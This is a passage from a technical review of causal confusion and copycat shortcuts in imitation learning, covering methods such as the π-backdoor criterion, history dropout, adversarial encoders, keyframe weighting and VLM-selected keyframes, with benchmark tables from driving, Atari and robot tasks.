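A learner that can't see part of the context can misread its own actions. The hidden variable can also distort what the recordings teach, which Ortega and colleagues treat as a separate problem. In 2020, Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim asked when recordings are enough for imitation if the expert and the learner have different sensors. Their answer was the π-backdoor criterion, which Tagor and colleagues describe as a complete test that uses only the causal graph. Kumor and colleagues extended it to sequences of decisions in 2021.

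For each action that can affect the outcome, the test looks for a set of observed variables that accounts for every association between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. To check a set, one deletes the arrows that leave the action and sees whether the action and the outcome are independent given the variables in the set.

Suppose ice on the road makes drivers brake and also makes accidents more likely. If drivers know about the ice only from a temperature display, a learner that also gets the display's readings can imitate them, because the display accounts for the whole link between the ice and the braking. If the drivers instead feel the ice through the steering wheel and the recorded data doesn't reflect it, the test fails.

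Swamy and colleagues try to reconcile such negative results with the practical success of learners that observe less than their experts did. They argue that a hidden variable is a lasting obstacle when it keeps changing and leaves a trace for only one step. If the road is icy throughout the trip, however, a learner can infer this from how the car responds.

### Mazes with wind and tremors

Tagor and colleagues applied the graphical approach to the maze tasks described earlier, in which the learner does better to ignore its compass. The compass is a collider, a common effect of the ant's orientation and the wind. Two independent causes become related once someone knows their common effect. If the compass points east, knowing that the ant faces north makes it more likely that the wind moved the needle. A learner that uses the compass therefore picks up a link between the wind and the expert's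 turns. Only position, joint angles and velocities pass the test.

For a run of 1,000 steps, the original procedure would have to examine a graph with thousands of variables, and the sets it returns grow as the run goes on. Tagor and colleagues assume that no cause acts over more than $k$ steps and that the graph has the same structure at every step, so they can solve the problem for a short run of $k+1$ steps and reuse the answer as a sliding window. They prove the resulting sets still pass the test. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, and most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

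The experiments combined the selected inputs with two existing methods of learning through practice, SQIL and IQ-Learn. SQIL gives the learner a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for its own, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. IQ-Learn estimates the long-term value of actions in a way that makes the expert's behaviour look rewarding. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

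| Maze | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, selected inputs | SQIL, selected inputs | IQ-Learn, selected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

In the humanoid mazes, ground tremors replace the wind and a vibration sensor replaces the compass. The last row is too noisy to rank the methods because the learners had only 100 test runs each and the expert rarely succeeded.

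While the wind or tremors followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, the practising learners that used the misleading sensor earned about as much reward as those that didn't, and sometimes more. They did worse only after the pattern changed, so closed-loop evaluation under the training conditions would not have revealed the problem.

Tagor and colleagues warn that a missing arrow in the graph can lead to choosing the wrong inputs. SQIL and IQ-Learn also need to practice in the environment, for up to two million steps here, so only the cloned policies learned from recordings alone.

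### Noise that lasts for more than one step

Noise in the expert's recorded actions also causes confounding if it persists over time. Suppose a drone pilot corrects half of the drone's distance from its course every second. The recorded movement also includes the effect of wind gusts, each of which pushes the drone for two seconds. A gust that has just pushed the drone to the right is often still pushing it to the right while the pilot steers left, so the recorded correction tends to be smaller than the pilot's own. If the gusts are independent of each other, cloning learns to correct only a quarter of the distance, no matter how long the recording is.

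*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, a separate 2022 paper by Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and Wu, uses instrumental variables to address this kind of problem, as Tagor and colleagues report. An instrument is a variable that is related to the input but not to the noise. The drone's position one second earlier qualifies, because the gusts that affect the current movement hadn't started yet. If the learner first predicts the current position from the earlier one and then fits the movement to that prediction, it recovers the correct figure of one half.

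These methods don't need a causal graph, but they usually require the noise to add to the action or to fade within a limited time. If a gust could last for ten seconds, the position one second earlier would no longer be a valid instrument.

### When the recordings leave out the context

Sometimes the context is missing from the recordings but visible to the learner later. For example, a hospital may remove patient details from its records for privacy. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this case with a learner that can practise in the environment but receives no reward.

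A robot learns to serve drinks from recordings in which 70% of customers got tea and 30% got coffee. Customers wear red or blue badges, and everyone with the same badge wants the same drink, but the recordings don't show the badges. Red means tea if 70% of the recorded customers wore red, and coffee if 30% did. Both possibilities fit the recordings perfectly, and a robot that serves by badge color gets every order wrong if it chooses the wrong one.

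The robot can solve this if 70% of its own customers wear red badges, as 70% of the recorded customers did. But if both groups are split evenly between the colours and the recordings show equal amounts of tea and coffee, the recordings are ambiguous again. Tennenholtz and colleagues define the ambiguity set as all the policies that would produce the same overall frequencies of states and actions. They prove that recordings alone can't rule out any policy in the set, because each one is the best policy for some possible reward.

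When the mix of contexts may have changed, imitation can produce the worst possible policy if the context affects only the reward, as with the drinks. If the context instead affects only how the environment responds, every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal, provided that the recordings cover all the contexts the learner will meet. Intuitively, the reward then depends only on the states and actions, so policies with the same state-action frequencies earn the same reward. Tennenholtz and colleagues also show that a learner that receives the true reward can still use the recordings safely by changing how often it samples each one.

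### Noisy measurements of what the expert knew

Recordings often contain a rough measurement of the hidden variable. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) give the example of a doctor who responds to how ill a patient is, while the records contain only imperfect test results. They are concerned that the measurements or the environment may change after training, for instance when another hospital uses different equipment.

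Bo and Ghassami propose that the learner should choose the action the expert would take most often if someone set the current state by hand. In the ice example, suppose the road is icy 30% of the time and drivers at moderate speed brake before a bend only on ice. Drivers choose moderate speeds more often on ice, so the road is icy in 60% of the recorded moments at that speed. A clone whose only input is the speed will therefore brake. If someone set the speed to moderate in all conditions, drivers would brake in only 30% of cases, so their policy does not brake.

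The reasoning is similar to that for the on-policy posterior. Once a policy that can't detect ice chooses the speed, a moderate speed is no longer evidence of ice.

The 30% figure has to come from recordings that never show the ice. Suppose the car has an unreliable ice sensor, which is on 80% of the time when the road is icy and 10% when it is dry. The recordings would then show that the sensor is on 31% of the time overall. At moments when the current speed is moderate, they might show the following:

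| Speed a moment earlier | Driver brakes | Ice sensor is on |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 70% | 59% |
| Fast | 20% | 24% |

The method looks for weights on the two rows that reproduce the overall sensor rate of 31%. These are 0.2 and 0.8, since 0.2 × 59% + 0.8 × 24% = 31%. The same weights give a braking rate of 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%, which is correct. This works because the sensor and the earlier speed are related to the braking only through the ice, so a mixture with the right sensor rate also has the right amount of ice. In matrix form, the formula is

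$$P(A_t^{(s)}) = P_{A \mid Z,s}\,(P_{W \mid Z,s})^{-1}\,P_W$$

Here $A_t^{(s)}$ is the action the expert would take if someone set the state to $s$, $Z$ is the previous state and $W$ is the measurement. The matrices hold the probabilities of each action and measurement given each previous state, and $P_W$ holds the overall probabilities of the measurements. The previous state and the measurement must each have at least as many possible values as the hidden variable and be informative enough about it. Every state must also be possible for every value of the hidden variable.

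Bo and Ghassami compared this policy with two clones in simulations. The clone that used only the current state got worse when the relationship between the state and the hidden variable changed, and the clone that also used the measurement got worse when the measurement process changed. The new policy remained stable in both cases. Its guarantee assumes that the hidden variable is as common after training as during it, so the policy could still be wrong in a much icier winter.

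One drawback of the policy is that it ignores the sensor when it acts. In the example, it would not brake on any icy bend, even if the sensor were right most of the time. Bo and Ghassami accept that cloning from the measurements is often sensible when nothing changes after training.

They also tested the method on hourly intensive care records. The vital signs were real, but the dataset didn't include the doctors' treatment decisions, so they simulated these with a rule based on the vital signs and the patient's earlier lactate level, a blood measurement hidden from the learner. The method had lower error than both clones when the patients or the measurement noise changed. The error compares predicted actions with the simulated expert's on recorded states, so the test measures how well the policies transfer to a new hospital but not how they perform when their own decisions affect the patient's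 next record.

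## The view that the shortcut can be trained away on recorded data

De Haan and colleagues' method needs a reward or an expert who answers questions, and Ortega and colleagues call training from recordings alone an open problem. Wen and colleagues are more optimistic about recordings because they address a narrower problem. They argue that when a policy receives past observations, the misleading variable is usually the previous action. An engineer who knows this in advance doesn't have to search for the variable and can change the training so that copying the previous action no longer scores well.

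Researchers have tried several ways to discourage copying before the policy controls anything, while keeping the rest of the history, which the policy needs.

### Hiding the past in half the examples

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a planner that the self-driving company Waymo trained on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. The planner receives top-down images of the road, the traffic lights, the route and the movement of other road users over the last second. Another image shows the car's own positions over the last eight seconds as a trail of dots.

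A network can predict the expert's next positions by extending the trail of the car's past positions. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. In most recorded frames of an approach, the trail already shows the car slowing down, so the network may learn to stop only when it sees the car slowing. When such a network drives, nothing makes the car start to slow, so it never stops.

Their remedy, history dropout, erases the trail from 50% of the training examples, leaving the car's current position and the other input images unchanged. In those examples, the network can use only the car's surroundings to predict that it will slow down.

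The experiments don't show how much history dropout helped, because all five versions of the planner used it. The simplest version, which added only dropout to behavioural cloning, handled stop signs and red lights well in simulation. However, it hit a parked car in about half of the trials that tested passing one, and it never recovered when a trial began with the car off course. To fix those faults, the researchers had to add artificial disturbances to the recorded paths and extra penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. They had also removed recordings in which the car stood still for a long time, which probably weakened the link between standing still and staying still.

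Dropout also has a weakness in principle. The network can detect whether the trail is present, so it could learn to rely on the road when the trail is missing and to extend the trail when it is present, as it always is when the policy drives.

Later tests were mostly discouraging. In five of Wen and colleagues' six simulated tasks, a version that dropped past observations earned less reward than plain cloning with history. They point out that dropout suits cases where the misleading variable is a single input, but in their tasks it is spread across many.

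### Removing the past action from the network's summary

Wen and colleagues instead constrain what the network extracts from its inputs. They split the policy into an encoder $E$, which compresses the observation history into a list of numbers $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which turns $e_t$ into an action. A third network, the adversary $D$, learns to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$. Training penalises the encoder whenever the adversary succeeds.

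The simplest form of the penalty would remove too much information. In the red-light example, the colour of the light alone is enough to infer the previous action in 98 of 99 steps, so the penalty would push the encoder to discard the light, which is the true cause of the expert's action.

The solution is to give the adversary the expert's next action $a_t$ as well. It can then guess that the previous action was the same, which is right in 98 of 99 steps whatever the encoder passes on. Knowing the light doesn't improve that guess, so the encoder can keep it. Only a record of the previous action itself would help, at the one step where the expert switched from brake to throttle. The penalty therefore falls on information about the past action that the next action doesn't share. Wen and colleagues call this a target-conditioned adversary, and the full objective is

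$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D(\mu_{e_t},a_t),\,a_{t-1})$$

The first term is the usual imitation error. The middle term is an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_{e_t}$ and a spread, the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution, and the term penalizes any departure of the distribution from pure noise. In the last term, $\mathcal{L}$ is the adversary's error in recovering the previous action. Because of the minus sign, $D$ is trained to minimize this error and $E$ to maximize it. The constants $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two penalties.

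The table shows average rewards over five training runs. The bottleneck column is the same method without the adversary.

| Task | Plain cloning with history | Bottleneck only | Bottleneck and adversary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,030 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 473 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 638 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −70 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 962 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
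| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,260 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the adversary adds a lot to the gain from the bottleneck. On HalfCheetah, the whole gain comes from the bottleneck, which uses no knowledge of the previous action. This supports Spencer and colleagues' point that better network design can explain part of the improvement. An adversary without access to the next action lowered the reward in four of the six tasks compared with the bottleneck alone, as the red-light example would suggest. DAgger did better than the full method on every task, with 1,000 expert queries on all but Humanoid, where it needed 500,000.

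Wen and colleagues also checked whether their method removed information about the previous action. In Hopper, they trained a new network to recover that action. Given only the expert's next action, the network's error was 5.00 thousandths. Adding the plain clone's $e_t$ reduced the error to 0.38 thousandths, but adding the $e_t$ of a policy trained with the adversary and no bottleneck gave an error of 5.97 thousandths. That policy's error in predicting the expert's next action on held-out data was more than ten times the plain clone's, but it earned more than twice the reward.

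The researchers reported in 2020 that the improvement on image inputs was "not significant yet".

### Giving more weight to the moments of change

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) leaves the network alone and changes how much each recorded frame counts. Its starting point is a comparison between two errors. Let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the share of frames, called changepoints, that nobody could predict from past actions. This is roughly the error of a policy that only copies. Let $\text{MSE}(\theta^{R*})$ be the imitation error of the policy that would earn the most reward. Training will prefer copying if

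$$\text{MSE}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP}$$

Even the best driver has some imitation error, because images are hard to interpret and experts are inconsistent. Suppose a policy that obeys the light makes three small slips in the 99 steps of the red-light recording. Its error is 3%, compared with 1% for copying. If the one changepoint counts five times, the total weight is 103, and the weighted error is 4.9% for copying and 2.9% for the policy that obeys the light. Wen and colleagues say the argument isn't fully rigorous, since some other policy could have a lower error than copying and also drive well.

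They find the changepoints by training a small network to predict each action from past actions only. Its squared error on a frame determines that frame's weight in the main training. They tried a step function, which gives a fixed higher weight to the frames with the largest errors, and a softmax, which makes the weight grow exponentially with the error. Computing the weights took less than 15 minutes on their largest dataset, and the finished policy runs exactly like one trained by plain behavior cloning. ALICE also reweights recorded frames, but it needs a simulator to determine which ones matter.

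They tested the method in the dense traffic of the NoCrash benchmark, using the 100-hour CARLA dataset. All the policies also learned to predict the car's speed, which is the partial remedy for inertia described earlier. The table gives the percentage of trips completed.

| Policy | Speed reading provided | Speed reading withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Latest frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Seven frames, plain cloning | 33.0 | 25.7 |
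| Seven frames, history dropout | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| Seven frames, adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 |
| Seven frames, keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| Seven frames, DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 |

When the policies were given a speed reading, keyframe weighting only brought the policy with history back to the level of the policy without history. Wen and colleagues think this is because history could add almost nothing but speed on this benchmark. Without the speed reading, history became useful, and keyframe weighting kept more of that benefit.

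Three other ways of choosing the weights did worse than no weighting. One of them, a standard technique called boosting, gives more weight to frames the policy gets wrong. The policy trained this way completed 3% of trips with the speed reading. The gain therefore seems to depend on emphasising the frames where copying fails, rather than hard frames in general.

Without the speed reading as an input, the reweighted policy also had a lower *unweighted* error than the plain clone, on both the training and held-out recordings. The plain clone was trained to minimise that error, so it hadn't found the best fit to its own training data. Copying in this case looks like a failure of optimisation, whereas the usual account is that the shortcut fits the data best.

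The weights need tuning. With a very high weight on changepoints, the policy learned too little from ordinary frames and sometimes couldn't even follow its lane. Wen and colleagues also mention the risk of wrongly recorded actions, which are hard to predict from past actions and would get a high weight.

### Offering an easier correct answer

If training settles on whatever solution is easiest to find, an engineer can supply an easy solution that is roughly right. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) calls this priming. A small network makes a rough estimate of the action from the latest frame alone. The main network takes the whole history and that estimate and outputs the final action. Both train on the same recordings. If no speed reading or brake light is visible in the latest frame, it doesn't show the previous action, so the estimate can't come from copying.

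The main network can still learn to copy the previous action. The method relies on theoretical work suggesting that networks learn nearly linear functions early in training. Using the estimate almost unchanged is nearly linear, while inferring the previous action from several frames is more complicated.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas, $1.5x^5+2x$ and $1.5x^4+2x$, which are close for $x$ between 0 and 1 and far apart between 1 and 2. They trained networks on data from the first formula, with $x$ only between 0 and 1, and gave each network either $x^5$ or $x^4$ as an extra input. Between 1 and 2, the network with $x^5$ followed the first formula with an error of 0.24. The network with $x^4$ followed the second formula with an error of 0.26, although its training data came from the first. The extra input can thus override the data, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that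 a badly chosen one could hurt performance.

### Separating memory from the current view

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses two networks. The memory network receives the frame history and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$. The policy network receives the current frame and an internal feature of the memory network, $m_t$, and predicts the action $a_t$.

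They want $m_t$ to contain as much information as possible about the next action beyond what the previous action already gives, which is the conditional mutual information $I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1})$. Once the previous action is known, knowing the next action is the same as knowing the change, so

$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) = H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}, m_t) \ge H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

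Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The inequality holds because ignoring $a_{t-1}$ cannot reduce the uncertainty about the change. The term $H(r_t \mid a_{t-1})$ depends only on the recordings, so making $m_t$ better at predicting the change raises the lower bound.

Storing the previous action is less useful for predicting changes in action than for predicting actions. It is still somewhat useful, since a driver whose brake is fully pressed can only ease off. Chuang and colleagues say that the objective doesn't guarantee the removal of all such information. They also block training signals from the policy network to the memory network, so that training the policy to predict the action itself can't bring the shortcut back. Without this block, completed trips fell from 52 to 45 in 100.

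To test for copying, they took frames in which the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, then replaced the history with copies of the current frame, as if the car had been standing still. The plain behavioral cloning policy then chose to stop in 41% of cases, compared with 23% for the policy with keyframe weighting and 16% for the one with residual prediction.

One of their own control experiments complicates the explanation. When the memory network learned to predict the previous action instead of the change, the policy completed 47% of trips, compared with 34% for a plain clone. If the gain came mainly from keeping the previous action out of the memory, this version should have failed. Its three runs varied a lot, but the result suggests that separating the two networks accounts for much of the improvement.

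The papers on priming and residual prediction both used dense NoCrash traffic without the speed reading. Their figures for the older methods are identical, so those results probably come from the same training runs. The first two columns show trips per 100 in the training town and weather.

| Policy | Completed | Timed out | Completed in a new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest frame only | 13.1 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
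| Plain cloning with history | 34.1 | 36.1 | 15.3 |
| History dropout | 35.6 | 20.3 | 11.3 |
| Adversary | 31.2 | 35.3 | 8.3 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 | 24.8 | 16.3 |
| Priming | 49.3 | 12.0 | Not tested |
| Residual prediction | 52.0 | Not given | 25.7 |
| DAgger, 150,000 expert labels | 42.7 | 23.0 | 12.0 |

History dropout nearly halved the timeouts but hardly changed the number of completed trips, presumably because cars that no longer got stuck went on to crash. Priming cut the timeouts by two thirds and also completed more trips. Priming and residual prediction differed by no more than the variation between runs. The adversary did slightly worse than plain cloning, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of adversarial training on images.

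There is reason for some caution about these results, partly because the baseline differs between papers. The plain clone completed 25.7% of trips in the 2021 paper and 34.1% in the 2022 paper, on what appears to be the same test. That gap is as large as the gain from keyframe weighting in the later table. Chuan Wen and Yang Gao also co-wrote all four papers, from the adversary to residual prediction, so the driving results are not independent. Chuang and colleagues used an older network as their base to isolate the copycat problem, and they note that other driving systems already scored higher on this simulator.

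Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), who were outside that group, return to the idea behind the adversary in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*. They object that splitting the network in two ties the remedy to one design. Instead, they add a penalty to ordinary cloning that measures how much the network's summary still reveals about past actions once the next action is known. The penalty is calculated with kernels, functions that score how similar two data points are, so no second network has to be trained against the first. They report that the method significantly outperforms earlier ones on benchmark datasets.

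### Shortcuts that appear as objects in the image

Some shortcuts are visible in a single frame, like the brake light. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) reports one that nobody had added deliberately. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a policy cloned from ordinary screens scored 3.1. When the researchers covered the points display, its score fell to −15.6. A policy trained with the display covered scored about 16 whether or not the display was visible, so the first policy had been using the points to choose its moves.

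Their method, OREO, doesn't require knowing which object is misleading. It first trains a network to compress images by giving each region the code of the closest pattern in a codebook of 512. Regions that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. During cloning, but not when the policy plays, each code has a 50% chance of being dropped, and all regions with that code disappear together. This removes the points display as a whole, whereas dropping scattered pixels would leave enough of it to read.

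Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games that displayed the previous action on the screen, with one frame as input. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the average score rose from 73% with plain cloning to 106% with OREO. The median rose only from 44% to 51%, so a few games account for much of the gain in the average. In Asterix, OREO scored 181 and plain cloning scored 292. Dropping random square patches without regard to objects gave a median of 50%.

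A policy trained this way spreads its attention over all objects, including irrelevant ones. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the expert's gaze to identify the relevant ones. An eye tracker recorded where people looked while they played Atari games or drove in CARLA. The researchers turned each gaze point into a blurred spot on the image, added fainter spots for where the person looked shortly before and after, and trained the network so that its strongest internal activity fell in the same places. The policy needs no eye tracker when it acts.

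The guarantee for this method assumes that the expert's gaze doesn't respond to misleading objects, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people get distracted. A gaze point also doesn't show what a driver notices in peripheral vision, although the added spots reduce this problem.

In CARLA, they trained on 200 demonstrations of ten driving tasks chosen for their risk of causal confusion. The driving score, which combines progress with penalties such as collisions, rose from 49.7 to 57.9 on familiar routes. They describe this gain as 76% larger than the next best method's. On unfamiliar routes, it rose from 17.0 to 25.6, but two other methods that use gaze reached 25.4 and 25.3. Each score comes from a single trained model, so the ranking on unfamiliar routes means little. They also trained on 15 Atari games, and no method was best on all of them. Experiments on two of the games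 suggest that gaze recordings for about 20% of the data are enough for reasonable results.

### What the designer has to know

| Method | What the designer must know or supply | Where it clearly beat plain cloning |
|---|---|---|
| History dropout | Which inputs show the past | Nowhere consistently: ahead on a few small control tasks, behind on others |
| Adversary | That the previous action misleads | Simulated bodies, from joint positions |
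| Leakage penalty | That past actions mislead | Benchmark control tasks |
| Keyframe weighting | That copying is the problem, and a suitable weighting | Simulated driving and control, from images |
| Priming | Which part of the input matters most | Simulated driving and control |
| Residual prediction | That the previous action misleads | Simulated driving and control, from images |
| OREO | Nothing about which object misleads, but objects must be visually distinct | Atari games, mostly from single frames |
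| Gaze | Where the expert looked | Atari games and simulated driving |

Knowing about the previous action helps only if the shortcut is to copy that action. The tests of priming and residual prediction withheld the car's speed. In the original inertia problem, the policy receives one image and a speed reading, so the latest frame already contains the shortcut. Priming with that frame would strengthen the reliance on speed, and history dropout would have no earlier frames to drop. This is a realistic concern because Lee's drone relied on its measured velocity when its last command was hidden.

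Removing information about past actions can also remove information the task requires. In the bandit problem of Swamy and colleagues, a learner that pulls an arm and gets negative feedback has to remember which arm it pulled to use that feedback. A recorded expert who knows the right arm never needs that memory, so the training objective doesn't reward the learner for keeping it. Methods that remove information about past actions suit tasks like driving, where the current scene mostly determines what to do and the history supplies speeds and hidden objects.

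The 2025 comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues included OREO, which improved further when they added the gaze penalty. It did not include any of the methods for preventing copying over time, a problem they say their own method isn't designed to solve. In robot manipulation, the usual precaution is still to give the policy no history.

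## The view that demonstrations cover too few histories

Sobol Mark and colleagues studied why adding history often makes robot policies worse. They conclude that demonstrations contain too few of the histories a policy produces when it acts. On this view, changing the training loss, as most methods against copying do, can't supply the missing histories.

### How histories multiply

Suppose a robot makes ten attempts to scoop up sugar, each of which succeeds or misses, so there are 1,024 possible histories. If the person recording the demonstrations misses 5% of the time, 91% of the demonstrations will contain at most one miss and so fall within just 11 of those histories. A policy that misses half the time would produce one of those 11 in about 1% of its runs. More recordings by the same person would mostly repeat them.

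This is a form of covariate shift that grows with the length of the history. On any one attempt, the policy is ten times as likely to miss as the operator, and reweighting the recordings might correct for that. But the policy is about 4,000 times as likely to produce any particular history of ten attempts with five misses. The robot may therefore hold the spoon above the bowl, as it does in every demonstration, after a sequence of events that was never demonstrated.

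The wrong cue is also hard to detect in such recordings, because the number of attempts differs from the number of successes only after a miss. After seven scoops without a miss, a network that counts attempts predicts the operator's next action as well as one that counts successes.

### Predicting longer action chunks

Sobol Mark and colleagues tested this account with diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a chunk of actions. Their three simulated tasks were the lemon task described earlier and two in which a robot arm types a password by pressing buttons. One password task always uses 1112134 but moves the buttons between runs. A robot that has just pressed 1 can't tell from that alone whether 1, 2 or 3 comes next.

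In each task, one policy received only the current images, another also received a window of evenly spaced past images, and a third received the true state of the task, such as the number of buttons pressed so far. The policy with past images did clearly worse than the one with the true state, but it did not collapse the way earlier work would suggest. In the fixed-password task, 55.5% of its presses were correct. One slip lowers this score a lot. A robot that presses 1 once too often and then carries on correctly types 1111213, which matches the password in only three of seven places.

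The length of the action chunks seems to be one reason the policy didn't collapse. The researchers trained two versions with plain history, one predicting 50 actions at a time and the other ten, then trained a classifier to read the number of presses so far from each network's internal features. The classifier worked well on unseen demonstrations for both versions. On the policies' own rollouts, its error was 2.9 times as high with chunks of 50. With chunks of ten, its error was 7.2 times as high and its accuracy was near chance.

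Shorter chunks also made the policy with plain history much worse at the task. They hardly affected the policy that received the true state, so they don't seem to make the movements harder. A policy that predicted 50 actions but executed only ten before taking a new observation still did much better than one trained to predict ten, so the benefit of longer chunks comes at least partly from what the network has to learn. The theory of compounding errors instead credits chunking with slowing the growth of mistakes. Presumably recent motion is enough to predict the next ten actions because they usually continue the current movement, while predicting 50 actions more often requires knowing which button comes next.

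### Training the network to count

Long chunks reduced the problem but did not remove it, so Sobol Mark and colleagues added a second loss during training. This loss required the image encoder to predict the true number of buttons pressed, which is what the policy needs to remember.

The encoder became better at counting on unseen demonstrations, but its accuracy on the policy's own rollouts fell from 86% to 18%, barely above the 14% expected from guessing among seven possible counts. The share of correct presses fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The encoder had apparently found features that track the count in an operator's smooth runs but not once the robot makes mistakes, though the researchers did not identify these features.

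They conclude that the bottleneck is coverage rather than the architecture or the training objective. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, since it tested one extra loss on one task. Chunk length is also part of the objective, and it made a large difference. A more direct test would add the missing histories, for example with DAgger. The closest result comes from a mug-swapping task on a real robot, where the policy with plain history first got worse with more demonstrations and then, with enough of them, matched the researchers' own method.

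### A few keyframes instead of the whole history

Big Picture Policies changes the policy's input and keeps the loss the same. It gives the policy the current images and a few keyframes, which are past images from moments that matter to the task. In the sugar example, a keyframe would show sugar dropping into the cup. Every run with two successful scoops then gives the policy much the same input, no matter how many misses came in between.

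A vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images, finds the keyframes. Once a second, it receives the current image from the robot's wrist camera and the one from a second earlier, along with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the hand has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl. If $\phi(o_k)$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the keyframes available to the policy at time $t$ during training are

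$$\mathcal{K}_t^{\Delta} = \{\,k \le t-\Delta \;:\; \phi(o_k)=1 \text{ and } \phi(o_{k-1})=0\,\}$$

The second condition keeps only the first of several "yes" answers in a row. The delay $\Delta$ is three seconds, because the VLM takes three to five seconds to answer. If the answers in the first six seconds are no, no, yes, yes, no and yes, the keyframes are at seconds 3 and 6, and the policy receives them starting at seconds 6 and 9. Training with this delay prepares the policy for the late answers it will get on the robot.

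The researchers tested the method on four tasks with a real two-armed robot. In Drawer Search, the robot looks for keys in six drawers. In Marshmallows, it moves two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then presses a button. Mug Replacement is the mug-swapping task. In Stacking Puzzle, the robot takes apart a stack of three coloured pieces and rebuilds it in the same order. The comparison included past-token prediction (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*), which trains the policy to predict its past actions as well as future ones. The table gives success rates, except in the puzzle row, which gives the average share of the task completed.

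| Task | Keyframes | Past-token prediction | Plain history | Current images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshmallows | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Mug Replacement | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Stacking Puzzle | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Drawer Search | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

The keyframe policy did best on every task, and its average is nearly 70% higher than past-token prediction's. The gaps on individual tasks are less certain. Drawer Search and Stacking Puzzle had 18 trials per policy, so a 33.3% success rate is six successes, compared with two for the policy without history. On the puzzle, the keyframe policy and past-token prediction each completed the whole task twice.

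Policies given plain history did worse than policies given none on two of the four tasks, and their failures there went beyond repeating the last action. In Marshmallows, the policy sometimes moved to the bowl and opened its gripper with nothing in it, or went back to grasp again after a successful grasp. It followed the usual order of a demonstration regardless of what the gripper held.

Keyframes have several drawbacks. Someone has to decide in advance which events matter for each task and write the question for the VLM. In Marshmallows, the VLM occasionally counted an empty-handed drop as a real one, and the robot then pressed the button too early. In Mug Replacement, some failures happened because the VLM's answer arrived late when the robot had to make its next decision soon after picking up a mug. The extra images raised training time on Drawer Search from 10 to 13 hours, though training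 with plain history took almost 22.

Better keyframe detection would probably help only a little. In Mug Replacement, a policy that received the right keyframe every time succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 60% when the VLM detected the keyframes. Most remaining failures came from situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, such as dropping the keys inside a drawer. Keyframes reduce the number of different histories, but the policy can't learn from them how to recover from mistakes that no operator made.

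### Predicting past actions

Torne and colleagues argue that recent diffusion policies have the opposite of the copycat problem, because the policies' future actions depend too little on their past ones. Predicting past actions makes the policy retain information about them, whereas Wen and colleagues' adversary trains a network to discard information about the previous action.

To save computation, the researchers first train the image encoder on short histories, then store its outputs for the recordings and train the rest of the policy on long sequences of those outputs. They report that, across four real and six simulated tasks, their method made long-history policies three times as successful and training more than ten times as fast.

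Sobol Mark and colleagues found that the benefit of past-token prediction depends on the task. In Mug Replacement, past actions show which mugs the robot has already moved, and past-token prediction did much better than plain history. It never succeeded in Drawer Search. There, the arm pulls back from a drawer in the same way whether it found no keys or failed to grasp them, so predicting that movement doesn't require knowing which happened. In the simulated lemon task, the operators had picked lemons in an arbitrary order, so predicting their past movements probably encouraged the network to memorise where particular lemons had been.

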